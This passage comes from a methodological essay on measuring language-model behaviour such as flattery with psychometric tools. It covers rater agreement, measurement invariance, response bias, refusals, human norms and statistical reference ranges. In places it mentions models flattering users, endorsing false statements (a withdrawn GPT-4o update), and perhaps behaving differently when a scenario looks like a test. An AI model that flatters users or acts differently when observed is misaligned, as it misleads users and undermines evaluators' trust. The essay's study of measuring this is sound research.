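A team can partly separate noise from real differences by asking the same people to rate some transcripts again after a delay. If one person's two scores for a transcript differ as much as different people's scores do, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each person repeats their own score, the differences between people are stable, though they could still come from different understandings of the rubric. Asking raters to explain their scores would help show whether they do. Neither Contreras nor Bentley and colleagues report second ratings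 by the same people, so readers cannot tell from their agreement figures how much of the disagreement is noise.

On either view, the mean is a sensible summary for ranking models by average flattery, provided that the raters resemble the people whose opinion matters. Decisions about individual replies require more detail. In the VERA-MH study, two clinicians outvoted a third in about a quarter of the majority ratings. Publishing the split would let readers see whether an LLM judge that disagreed with the majority had matched the third clinician's rating or given one that no clinician supported.

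## Whether scores can be compared between models, and with human norms

Even if raters agree on every transcript, the same score can mean different things for two models. A comparison is fair only if the instrument works the same way for both, a condition that psychometricians call measurement invariance. Most of the evidence on language models comes from questionnaires, which often don't meet this condition. Some of the causes affect only questionnaires, but others also affect ratings of a model's behaviour.

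### Equal tendencies, unequal scores

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a definition from 1993 to language models. An instrument is invariant if respondents with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write a respondent's score on one item as

score = α + λ × ξ + ε

Here ξ is the respondent's level of the construct and ε is noise. The loading λ is how much the score rises when ξ rises by one point, and the intercept α is the expected score when ξ is zero. Metric invariance requires λ to be the same in every group, and strong invariance requires α to be the same as well. An item shows differential item functioning if respondents from different groups have different expected scores on it despite having the same ξ.

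In the flattery scenario about a food supplement, a user insists that it works despite the trial results. Suppose models A and B both have a flattery level of 4, and α is 0 and λ is 1 on most scenarios, so each model's expected score there is 4. But B's developer has trained it to add a medical caution to every answer about health, even when it endorses the user's claim. Raters mistake the caution for disagreement and score B's replies two points lower. On this scenario B's α is −2 and its expected score is 2, although it flatters as much as A. B's average would fall by 0.1 if one of 20 scenarios were about health, and by a full point if ten were.

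The scores would look the same if B really did flatter less about health. A statistical test can show that B scores unusually low on those scenarios, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out why.

### Why the usual tests are weak with few models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested for differential item functioning with a large sample of models. They had about 100 models answer translated maths problems and exam questions, and checked whether each item kept its relative difficulty. For each language, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty as anchors to put that language on the same scale as English. They then tested whether each remaining item was still unusually hard or easy. They traced the instability to particular items that shifted in translation, not to an effect of each language as a whole.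 These items measure ability, so flattery scenarios may behave differently.

Comparisons between developers have few models in each group. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared three models from Chinese providers with six from other countries. Their permutation test compares the real grouping with every other way of picking three models out of nine. There are 84 possible groupings, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/84, or .012. If a team ran this test on all 157 of the study's questionnaire items, with the study's correction for multiple tests, at least 38 items would have to reach that minimum before any counted as significant. Running each model more times would not lower the minimum.

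Factor analysis, the standard method for testing invariance, estimates α and λ from differences among many respondents. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) left factor analysis out of their study of 17 models because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few pre-trained ones.

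Even data from thousands of unrelated models would not reveal a bias that affects every item equally. If raters scored model B two points too low on all 20 scenarios, B would look exactly like a model that flatters less.

Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of models' cultural values, notes that the human survey index it is based on fails the strict test across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. Dropping the requirement wouldn't make an unfair comparison fair, but the objection is a good reason to report how far an item shifts a model's total, as well as whether the item passes a test.

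### Response bias in 56 models

Many models favour particular answers whatever the question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* found signs of this even in ability tests, where items that the same models tended to get right often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes".

In this 2026 study of 1,348 models, the pattern was stronger when models chose a letter than when the text of the options was scored.

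In questionnaires, such preferences can outweigh the trait itself. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already completed. Of these models, 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as

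answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + ε

The midpoint of the scale is m (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's trait level. The value of k is 1 for a forward item, where agreeing indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. The response bias b is a pull towards one end of the scale, regardless of the item's content.

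Two invented models show how balanced wording exposes the bias:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Trait level | 3 | 4 |
| Response bias | +1 | 0 |
| Average answer to forward items | 4 | 4 |
| Average answer to reverse-keyed items | 4 | 2 |

A questionnaire with only forward items would give both models a 4. Reverse-keyed items separate them, because a trait moves the forward and reverse averages in opposite directions while a bias moves them in the same direction. The trait level is the midpoint plus half the difference between the averages (forward minus reverse), and the bias is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint.

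Across many respondents, the correlation between the two averages shows whether trait or bias accounts for more of the differences. For the five traits, this correlation ranged from −.82 to −.69 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. If ρ is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the combined trait and bias variance, which is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

These percentages depend on which models are in the group. With a bias variance of .25, bias accounts for 83% of the total if the trait variance is .05, but only 20% if the trait variance is 1. Models that developers have trained towards similar conduct could therefore have a high bias share without an unusually large bias. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, and leaving them out lowers the range from 81–90% to about 78–87%. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight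 ones. Their typical bias matched the human median on two traits and was about twice as large on two others. Only ten of the 56 models were proprietary, so the 81–90% figure is a poor guide to leading models.

Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 instruments, including risk questionnaires and gambling tasks. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was about zero, and alpha was negative. The result held across ten prompting variations and for both smaller and larger models.

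Even with balanced wording, a preference for socially desirable answers is scored as a trait, because it moves forward and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, as a trait would. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations. Reverse-keyed items reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. According to Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, the models could infer after a handful of questions that they were taking a personality survey.

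### Questions that models leave unanswered

Shao and colleagues gave their nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes, five times in Chinese and five times in English. In the prompt, they instructed the models to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. If a model answered "N/A", refused or gave an unusable reply, the software resubmitted the item, for up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer.

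Even after these retries, 13.3% of items had no answer. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models from the same family also differed, with the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash leaving 16.8% unanswered. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the rates were 34.1% in English and 6.5% in Chinese. The models left 27.4% of the items on emotional stability unanswered, but less than 3.4% of those on dominance or sadistic impulses. A classifier given only the pattern of missing answers identified the model in 67–78% of cases, compared with 11% for random guessing.

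The retries hide some refusals. If a model declines an item 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will decline all five times in only 33% of cases (0.8⁵). In the rest, the data will contain an answer even though the model usually declines the item.

Shao and colleagues analyse unanswered items separately, but calculate each trait score only from the items the model answered. This biases a comparison if models decline particular kinds of item, and the same problem arises with rated behaviour. Suppose two models flatter equally, and both have an expected score of 2 on each of 12 factual scenarios and 7 on each of eight emotional ones. Model A replies to all 20, while model B refuses six of the emotional ones.

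| Treatment of the refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop B's six refusals | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Compare only the 14 scenarios that both answered | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Score each refusal 0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Score each refusal 10 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

Comparing only the shared scenarios is fair, but it leaves out most of the emotional conversations. Scoring a refusal 0 is reasonable if the team only wants to know how much flattery users receive, but it doesn't show how B would have replied. The last two rows give B's lowest and highest possible averages, which shows how much the result depends on the missing replies. A team should always report the refusal rate beside the score. For an instrument that measures caution, refusals are part of the construct, and dropping them would remove the most cautious responses.

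Missing answers can also undo the effect of balanced wording. On a ten-item scale with five items keyed in each direction, model P would score 3, its true trait level. If it declined four of the reverse-keyed items, the average of the other six would be 3.7. Meyer and colleagues avoided missing answers in the open-weight models by restricting their output to valid options. But a model that would otherwise have declined then has to pick one of those options, and its choice may depend more on the format than on the question.

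### What a human norm can say about a model

Shao and colleagues also compared the models with 603,322 people who had completed one of the questionnaires, a 50-item measure of five personality traits. For each trait, they calculated

z = (model's average score − human average) / human standard deviation

If human scores follow a bell curve, a model with a z-score of 1.5 scored higher than about 93% of the people. The models generally scored higher than people on four of the five traits, with the largest differences on conscientiousness and emotional stability. Their scores overlapped most with human scores on extraversion.

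A high z on conscientiousness shows that a model's answers describe a more conscientious respondent than most people's answers do. Concluding that the model is more conscientious than most people would require invariance between people and models, which Shao and colleagues say they do not assume. Sühr and colleagues explain that researchers fit and validate a personality test on a defined human population. Outside that population, the same answers need not reflect the same trait or predict the same behaviour.

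An ordinary score is no better evidence of a human-like trait. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages are often close to the middle of the scale, and a model can score there by giving the same answer to every item. Suppose people average 3.2 on a trait, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a model answers 4 to every item of a balanced questionnaire. Reverse scoring turns half of the 4s into 2s, so the model scores 3.0. Its z-score is about −0.3, close to the 39th percentile, even though its answers did not depend on the questions.

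The missing answers also weaken the comparison. The people answered all 50 items, but the models left unanswered 27.4% of the emotional stability items and 22.0% of the conscientiousness items, the two traits on which they differed most from people. The human sample consists of whoever completed the questionnaire online, so it provides what NCME calls user norms.

Formal tests of invariance between people and models often use simulated people, with one model answering as many different individuals. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested whether a scale's items grouped into the same four factors for real and simulated respondents. The fit was narrowly unacceptable and worsened under stricter forms of invariance. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had more mixed results. Simulated respondents from Gemma 4 31B preserved the human grouping of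 personality items under several kinds of prompt, while those from Qwen 3.5 Plus often did so only after items were removed. Such studies test how well a model imitates people, so they don't show whether the answers it gives as itself are comparable with human answers.

### Item order, wording and actual behaviour

Questionnaire scores can also change with the order of the questions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave open-weight models two personality questionnaires in 250 random orders at a temperature of 0. Even for models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Averaging nine questions would reduce this to 0.1 if the shifts were independent, but earlier answers in the same conversation can influence many later ones. Rewriting the questions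 for language models did not make the answers more stable. Asking each question in a new conversation, as Meyer and colleagues and Shao and colleagues did, removes order effects.

The order of the answer options also affects models' answers. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on a sexism questionnaire. Changing the punctuation at the end of the prompt had less effect, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers.

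Jung and colleagues then compared the questionnaires with behaviour by measuring sexist language in reference letters that the models wrote for men and women, and racial differences in the neighbourhoods that the models recommended. Models that scored lower on the sexism and racism questionnaires tended to show more of the corresponding bias in these tasks. The two questionnaires did correlate with each other at .47, as expected from studies of people, but with 17 models the 95% interval runs from about zero to .78, so even this support for the questionnaires is weak. A correlation between the questionnaires also would not show that they predict behaviour.

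In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked values and personality traits for eight open-weight models, first by questionnaire scores and then by the probability each model assigned to prepared replies to realistic user queries. Rankings from two questionnaires for the same constructs correlated at .74 on average for values and .77 for personality, but questionnaire rankings correlated with reply-probability rankings at only .11 to .31. For people, questionnaire scores did help to predict which of the prepared replies they identified with.

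The wording of the questionnaires may explain part of this gap. When asked which construct an item measured, the models did well on questionnaire items (average F1 scores of .69 to .83, where 1 is perfect) but poorly on the realistic queries and replies (.09). Song and colleagues then rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. After the rewrite, the intended traits explained 24% of the variance in answers to the personality questionnaire, down from 49%. The drop on the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could have been due to chance. The probability a model assigns to a prepared reply is also only a stand-in for what it would write freely.

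### Which problems also affect rated behaviour

A model that replies in its own words has no number or letter to favour, so the response bias in questionnaires cannot affect its score in the same way. But the bias can still affect behavioural tasks with fixed options. If option B is always the riskier gamble, a model that favours the letter B will look like a risk-taker. Making A the riskier option in half of the problems separates a preference for the letter from a preference for risk.

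An LLM judge also gives numerical ratings, so it may have its own response bias. If the same judge scores every model, a constant bias acts like leniency or severity.

Refusals and translation can distort ratings of behaviour as much as they distort questionnaire scores. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive topics may trigger responses learned in safety training that subtler tasks do not. Blunt scenarios could therefore make a model look better behaved than it is in ordinary use, and the effect could be larger for some models than for others.

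Models may also behave differently if a scenario looks like a test. The low recognition scores that Song and colleagues found for realistic queries are only partly reassuring, because a model could fail to name the construct and still detect that a conversation is artificial. A team could check by writing each flattery scenario in two versions, one plain and one with the irrelevant details and typing errors of a real conversation. If model A scored two points higher on the realistic version than on the plain one, and model B scored the same on both, a ranking based on the plain version would be unreliable.

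People can provide a norm for rated behaviour as well. A team could ask several hundred people to reply to the 20 flattery scenarios, mix their replies with the models', and have raters score them all without knowing who wrote which. A model's percentile would then compare its behaviour with people's, without assuming that the model has a personality trait. The team would still have to choose the people carefully, since friends might flatter more than professional advisers. Raters may also recognise a model's replies by their length and formatting. If they then judged those replies more harshly than the same words from a person, the comparison would again fail the test of invariance.

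## Building reference ranges from a small set of related models

Comparing a model with people doesn't show whether its score is unusual for a language model. That requires scores from other models, and the result depends on which models the team includes. Ye and colleagues say the right reference population for language models is still undefined. Studies typically report raw scores alone, use human norms, or compare whichever models the researchers happened to test.

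### Choosing the population

Suppose a model scores 4.2 on the flattery instrument. With invented figures and bell-shaped distributions, its percentile could be anything from 16 to 88:

| Reference population | Mean | Standard deviation | Percentile of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All released models | 5.0 | 1.6 | 31 |
| Current frontier models | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88 |
| The developer's own earlier models | 4.8 | 0.6 | 16 |
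| All models, weighted by use | 3.6 | 1.2 | 69 |

The last percentile counts conversations instead of models, so 69% of conversations take place with a model that flatters less.

A buyer choosing between current products needs the second row, and a developer checking a new release may prefer the third. Weighting by use suits someone who wants to know how much flattery the public encounters, but usage figures are often private and change quickly. The set of all released models is the easiest to describe and probably the least useful, because it includes many models that nobody would choose now.

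In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) had 18 models from six developers fill in blanks in short passages, choosing between options that ran from 1 to 5 on a tendency such as deference to authority. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.73 on deference to authority, the highest of the three Anthropic models but below the average of 1.81 for all 18.

Older models also tended to score worse. Across four major version changes at four developers, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons of undesirable tendencies. Small updates within a generation showed no such pattern. A new model will therefore look better behaved when compared with a population that mixes generations than when compared only with its current competitors.

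If the population is small enough, the team can avoid sampling error by testing all of it. Suppose there are 12 current frontier models and the team tests every one. A rank of "third highest of 12" then has measurement error but no sampling error. Sampling error returns if the team applies the range to models it has not tested, including next month's releases. Bosnjakovic does not treat the 18 models as a random sample, so the conclusions extend to similar test items but not to other models, which a reference range for future models would have to cover.

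### What counts as one member

A model's behaviour depends on its system prompt and settings as well as its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Jeong treats this combination as the unit of measurement, so the same weights with two system prompts count as two members of the set. The difference between them can be large. In experiments reported in *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), instructions in the system prompt overrode a model's usual cooperativeness. On Jeong's index, the effect ranged from .75 in a trust game to .10 in chess.

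Counting combinations can overstate the sample size. Anand's 42 systems, for example, came from 14 models. If scores from the same weights correlate at .5, the average across those 42 systems is about as precise as an average across 21 unrelated ones.

A norm that describes models as their developers release them should include each set of weights once, with its default prompt and fixed settings, while a norm that describes products should include each product with its own prompt. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model's default tendencies from the characters that prompts can elicit from it. Role-play prompts belong only in a study of those characters, because they would widen a reference range meant to describe default behaviour.

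### The Model Temperament Index

The most explicit attempt at a baseline is Jeong's Model Temperament Index (MTI). It is part of a larger programme that *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) sets out for describing, classifying and treating faults in AI models as medicine does disease. The programme's format for case reports, M-CARE, has 13 sections and an assessment on four axes. Jeong used it to write up 20 cases in five categories of disorder.

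Jeong argues that nobody can diagnose a disorder without first knowing the normal range of variation. In early experiments, a Mistral model reacted so strongly to its surroundings that Jeong thought it had a disorder. Jeong later decided the reaction reflected temperament, and developed the MTI to provide the missing baseline.

The index has four axes, each scored from 0 to 1. Reactivity is how much a model's output changes when the wording or setting changes but the task does not. Compliance is the share of scenarios in which the model abandons a stated opinion during five turns of pressure from a user. Sociality is the attention it gives to feelings and relationships without being asked, and resilience is how well the quality of its answers holds up under overload, contradictory information and false premises. Scores become letters in a four-letter code at these cut points:

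| Axis | Low | Mixed | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Below .20 | .20 to .30 | Above .30 |
| Compliance | Below .30 | .30 to .60 | Above .60 |
| Sociality | Below .15 | .15 to .25 | Above .25 |
| Resilience | .70 or below | None | Above .70 |

Jeong derived the cut points from clusters in the scores of ten small open-weight models (1.7 to 9 billion parameters), then used them to classify the same ten models. Jeong acknowledges the circularity and calls the cut points provisional. The published codes do not always follow the cut points. For example, Mistral's sociality score of .18 is in the mixed band, but its code has the letter for low sociality. Applying the cut points strictly would change one letter in the codes of five of the ten models.

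Ten models are also too few to show what is normal. One of them, a base version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions, scored .54 on resilience. If the normal range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, its lower limit is .62 with the base model and .79 without it. DeepSeek-R1 scored .75, so it falls within the normal range only if the reference group includes the base model.

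*M-CARE* named its disorders a month before the MTI paper appeared, which is awkward for Jeong's argument. Most of *M-CARE*'s 20 cases rest on the two weakest of its four levels of evidence. Only one is a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. *Model Medicine* itself says that the MTI still needs validation beyond initial case studies and that its treatment framework is entirely theoretical.

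Jeong is right that calling behaviour unusual requires a baseline, but behaviour can be called harmful without one. *M-CARE* cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after users noticed that the model praised ordinary messages and endorsed false statements. OpenAI could recognise this as a fault without a distribution of flattery scores.

### Larger sets of models

Several studies cover more models, though none was designed to build a norm. Contreras's study has human and LLM ratings of replies from 25 models. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, with repeated runs at several temperatures. The repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but the answers are self-reports.

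Osterbur, working independently, had three LLM judges rate more than 50 models in six contexts. Models rated as deeper and more authentic were also rated higher on disinhibition, a combination of traits such as aggression and grandiosity (correlations of .46 to .72). A halo effect could explain some of this, since the same judges gave both ratings, but disinhibition also correlated with scores on external capability tests (.60 to .71). If the link is real, a reference range that pools weak and strong models would make ordinary strong models look disinhibited.

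Medical laboratories face a similar choice about whether to split a population by age or sex. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* (Davis and Hamilton, 2021) gives a rule of thumb that separate ranges are worthwhile if the groups' averages differ by more than 25% of the width of the combined range. For a flattery range from 1.1 to 6.9, that would be about 1.5 points. Each group then needs its own full sample, and there are rarely enough language models for that. Adjusting scores for a continuous measure of capability would keep all the models in one group.

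### Steps for a norm

*Norms and Standardized Scores* quotes the main American testing standards on what a norm should report. The list includes the population, how the researchers sampled it, participation rates, any weighting, the dates of testing and the precision of the norm. For language models, the steps might be:

1. Choose the population and list every model that belongs to it on a given date.
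2. Test all of them, or draw a sample that covers as many developers as possible. Record which models are missing and why, such as lost access or too many refusals.
3. Fix the scenarios, system prompt, temperature, number of replies, rubric and judges. Ye and colleagues note that the field has no agreed settings, so the team has to publish its own.
4. Score every model, and remove an extreme score only if something went wrong in producing it.
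5. Convert the scores to z-scores or percentiles.
6. Calculate the reference range and the uncertainty of each limit.
7. Publish the full list of scores with exact model versions and the date, since norms for language models age quickly.

The third step also applies to models the team later compares with the norm. If each reference score is an average of five runs, a new model also needs five runs, because a single run varies more and would fall outside the range too often. Davis and Hamilton warn against averaging measurements from a person's two eyes for the same reason, since a patient's result will come from one eye. Shao and colleagues' comparison with human norms has the reverse mismatch. They averaged ten administrations for each model but had only one per person, so the human range is wider partly because of error that averaging mostly removed from the models' scores.

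Automatic rules for removing extreme scores are risky with skewed data. Davis and Hamilton describe a common rule that rejects about two values per million from a bell curve but two per thousand from a moderately skewed distribution. Such a rule could remove the most flattering model in the sample, which may be the most informative one.

A z-score preserves the size of the gaps between models, but turning it into a percentile requires assuming a shape for the distribution. A percentile taken directly from ranks doesn't require this, but with 25 models it moves in steps of four points, and the highest score gets the same percentile whether it leads by 0.1 or by 4.

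A team that lacks the resources to build its own reference range can check a published one instead. In Davis and Hamilton's procedure, the team tests 20 members of the local population and accepts the published range if no more than two fall outside it. A correct range passes this check 92% of the time, but a range that leaves out 15% of the local population would still pass 40% of the time.

### Normal-theory, rank-based and tolerance intervals

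A reference range is an estimate from a sample, and methods for calculating it differ in how they allow for sampling error. Suppose 25 unrelated models have a mean flattery score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Method | Calculation | Range | What it is designed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple normal range | Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations | 1.1 to 6.9 | Hold 95% of models if the sample mean and standard deviation are exactly right |
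| Prediction interval | Mean ± 2.10 standard deviations | 0.8 to 7.2 | Hold the next model's score 95% of the time |
| Tolerance interval | Mean ± 2.63 standard deviations | 0.1 to 7.9 | Hold at least 95% of all models, with 95% confidence |
| Rank-based interval | Lowest to highest score | Depends on the sample | Hold the next model's score 92% of the time |

The first three assume a bell-shaped distribution. The rank-based interval works for any continuous distribution, but 25 models are too few for it to reach 95%.

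Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja (2020), in *Reference range*, argue that only a tolerance interval should be called a reference range. A 95% prediction interval contains 95% of the population on average over many studies, but a team has only one study. In their simulations, the prediction interval contained less than 95% of the population in 39% of samples of 20 and 46% of samples of 150. As samples grow, this share approaches half, but the shortfall becomes small. *Determining reference ranges and sample sizes in parallel-group studies* also treats reference ranges as tolerance intervals.

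The choice between a prediction interval and a tolerance interval matters little in large samples. For 210 blood glucose readings, Liu and colleagues obtained a prediction interval of 4.49 to 6.12 and a tolerance interval of 4.43 to 6.19. With only 25 models, however, the tolerance interval covers nearly four-fifths of a scale from 0 to 10, so almost no model would count as unusual. If a score outside the range only means that someone reads the transcripts, false alarms do little harm and the prediction interval is more useful. The tolerance interval is the appropriate one for publicly stating that a model is abnormal.

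### How many models a range needs

The 2.5th percentile is the score with 2.5% of the population below it. A common formula gives it the rank 0.025 × (n + 1) in a sample of n, counting from the lowest score. With 39 models the rank is exactly 1, so the lowest score is the estimate. With fewer models the rank is below 1, and no score in the sample corresponds to it. Even with 39, each limit depends on a single model, which may be unusual, and the range from the lowest to the highest score has only a 59% chance of containing at least 95% of the population. Raising that chance to 95% requires 93 models, according to a formula in Liu and colleagues.

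The main guideline for clinical laboratories is Horowitz (2010), *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory*, which its publisher reaffirmed in 2020. According to *An innovative approach based on real-world big data mining*, the guideline's minimum is 120 people, because a rank-based 90% confidence interval for each limit requires that many. With 120 people, the chance that all of them score above the true 2.5th percentile is .975¹²⁰, or 4.8%, just under the 5% that a 90% interval allows for error on each side. The same reasoning gives the minimums reported in *Sample size, power and effect size revisited*, which are 146 people for a 95% interval and 210 for a 99% interval.

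The figure of 120 is neither a guarantee of precision nor always necessary. Davis and Hamilton recommend that the confidence interval for a limit be less than a fifth as wide as the reference range. As few as 55 members can achieve this if the distribution is bell-shaped, while *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* cites a recommendation of up to 700 for highly skewed measures. Davis and Hamilton also pass on advice for small samples, which covers most existing studies of language models:

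| Members | What to report |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | No reference data |
| 11 to 19 | A ranked list of scores with the median or mean |
| 20 to 39 | A histogram, the median or mean, the lowest and highest scores, and a range from a robust or normal-theory method |
| 40 to 119 | A range, possibly by bootstrapping |
| 120 or more | A rank-based range with a confidence interval for each limit |

Jeong's ten models fall in the first row, Bosnjakovic's 18 in the second and Contreras's 25 in the third.

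With 25 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is .78 to 1.39 times the estimate, or 1.2 to 2.1 for an estimate of 1.5. Even if the mean were exactly 4, the true central 95% of scores could be as narrow as 1.7 to 6.3 or as wide as the bottom of the scale to 8.1. The upper limit of the simple normal range, 6.9, has a 90% confidence interval of about 6.1 to 7.8, so a model that scores 7 is too close to the limit to classify.

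### Models from the same developer

Those calculations assume unrelated models. Developers reuse data, training methods and sometimes weights, so models from the same developer tend to behave alike. If a developer's four models correlate at .5 with each other, we can apply the formula for the effective number of judges to models and divide their number by 1 + 3 × .5 = 2.5. Twenty-five models in families of four then provide about as much information as 10 independent models.

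That figure applies to the mean. The standard deviation loses less precision, because the loss depends on the square of the correlation. The divisor is 1 + 3 × .25 = 1.75, so the 25 models count as about 14. The confidence interval for the standard deviation still widens to between .72 and 1.61 times the estimate. The tolerance interval from the table above would run from about −0.6 to 8.6, which is almost useless on a 0 to 10 scale.

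Bosnjakovic's results suggest that .5 is a reasonable guess for the correlation between models from the same developer. The standard deviation of the developers' averages was between .84 and 2.09 times the typical standard deviation among one developer's models. With about three models per developer, those ratios imply correlations of roughly .3 to .8, depending on the tendency. The 18 models would then provide about as much information as 7 to 12 independent ones. Estimates from six developers are crude, but the dependence is almost certainly large enough to matter.

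Adding developers therefore helps more than adding models. At a correlation of .5, 24 models count as about 10 independent models if they come from six developers and 16 if they come from 12. Contreras's sample is better than most because its 25 models came from 17 developers and could count as up to 19.

Davis and Hamilton discuss reference ranges for eye measurements, where a person's two eyes give related values, much as models from one developer do. Their simulations support using both eyes to estimate the reference limits, but resampling people rather than eyes when bootstrapping the uncertainty. The equivalent for language models is to resample whole developers, which works poorly with only six developers because there are few distinct samples to draw. Model families of unequal size also need weights, or the developer with the most releases will dominate the reference range.

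### Partial pooling

A team can also model the dependence directly by treating each score as an overall mean plus a developer effect and a model effect. Let V_d be the variance between developers and V_m the variance between one developer's models. The estimate for a developer with k tested models is then a compromise between its own average and the overall one:

estimate = w × developer's average + (1 − w) × overall average

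w = V_d / (V_d + V_m / k)

This method, called partial pooling, keeps a developer with one or two tested models from receiving an extreme estimate by luck. On Bosnjakovic's scale for false balance (giving both sides equal weight when the evidence favours one), Meta's three models averaged 1.67 and all 18 models averaged 1.46. If V_d and V_m are equal, w is .75 and the estimate for Meta is 1.62. If Meta had only one tested model, scoring 1.67, w would be .5 and the estimate would be 1.57.

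The two variances also give separate ranges for new models from unfamiliar and familiar developers. Suppose each variance is half of the flattery variance of 2.25. The range for a new model from an unfamiliar developer is still 1.1 to 6.9. If the developer's models are known to average 3, the range is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.06, or 0.9 to 5.1. A score of 6 for a new model from that developer would be ordinary for language models in general but unusual for the developer, so it might be worth investigating.

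A standard statistical model with one V_m for all developers would overstate the variation at Anthropic and understate it at Meta. Anthropic's three models scored within 0.05 of one another on false balance, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.23 and Meta's other two models scored 1.34 and 1.44. Bosnjakovic kept the small Llama model in the analysis because companies use such models to handle traffic cheaply. Removing it would have moved Meta from worst of the five developers to third.

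Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that using a single effect per language family means ignoring the structure within families and assuming all families are equally close-knit. Linguists therefore increasingly use family trees. A tree for language models could place a fine-tuned model beside the open weights it came from, even if different companies released them. But developers do not always disclose what they trained on, and a model trained on another model's outputs has more than one parent.

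Partial pooling cannot make up for a shortage of developers. With six developers, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between developers runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate, even if each developer's true average is known.

### Placing one model within the range

Both the norm and the individual model's score are uncertain. At a reliability of .80, the standard error of measurement is √(1 − .80) = .45 standard deviations. A model that scores one standard deviation above the mean would be at the 84th percentile if its score were exact. But the 95% interval for its true score is .12 to 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, so the model could be between the 55th and 97th percentiles. At the reliability of .64 in the first flattery example, the interval would be from the 43rd to the 99th percentile.

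A profile should show the interval around a model's percentile, because the percentile alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. With a reliability of .80, the strongest claim the score supports is something like "probably above average, and possibly among the highest." Narrowing the interval requires more scenarios, replies or raters for the model being assessed. Testing more reference models would only make the norm more precise.

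Each 95% range excludes 5% of ordinary models by design, so an ordinary model scored on 18 unrelated scales would have a 60% chance of falling outside at least one range (1 − .95¹⁸). The chance is lower if the scales are related, but one unusual score in a long profile is still weak evidence that anything is wrong.

### Skewed scores and scores at the floor

Behavioural scores often bunch at one end of the scale because most models seldom show the behaviour. In Jeong's compliance data, for example, four of the ten models never changed their opinion under pressure and scored 0, while one always did and scored 1. The mean and standard deviation are both .37, so the simple normal range is −.35 to 1.09. This range contains every possible score, so no model could be classed as unusual.

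If scores are skewed but not clustered at the minimum, a team can take logarithms or square roots, calculate the range and convert its limits back to the original scale. Davis and Hamilton note that a range calculated this way needs a larger sample than one from data that were already bell-shaped. Tied zeros stay tied after transformation, and they also hide differences between models. If Jeong used ten scenarios, as the published rates suggest, a model that never gave way could still have a true rate as high as 26%. More scenarios, or harder ones, would separate these models better than any statistical method.

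The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. Fedorinina and colleagues used it to measure how much each model's answers varied. DeepSeek-R1 had a median of 0% across scales but a maximum of 223.6%. Five runs produce exactly that figure if four score 0 and the fifth scores anything higher, whether 1 or 100. Fedorinina and colleagues advise caution with such values. A standard deviation in scale points would be easier to interpret.

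A one-sided limit is often the better choice for scores that cluster at the bottom of the scale. For example, a team measuring flattery needs only the 95th percentile if nobody would object to a model that never flatters. A rank-based estimate of that limit requires 19 models, compared with 39 for a two-sided range, and a confidence interval for it requires 59 instead of about 120. Caution scores need both an upper and a lower limit, since a model can refuse too much or too little.

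### Typical scores that may be unsafe

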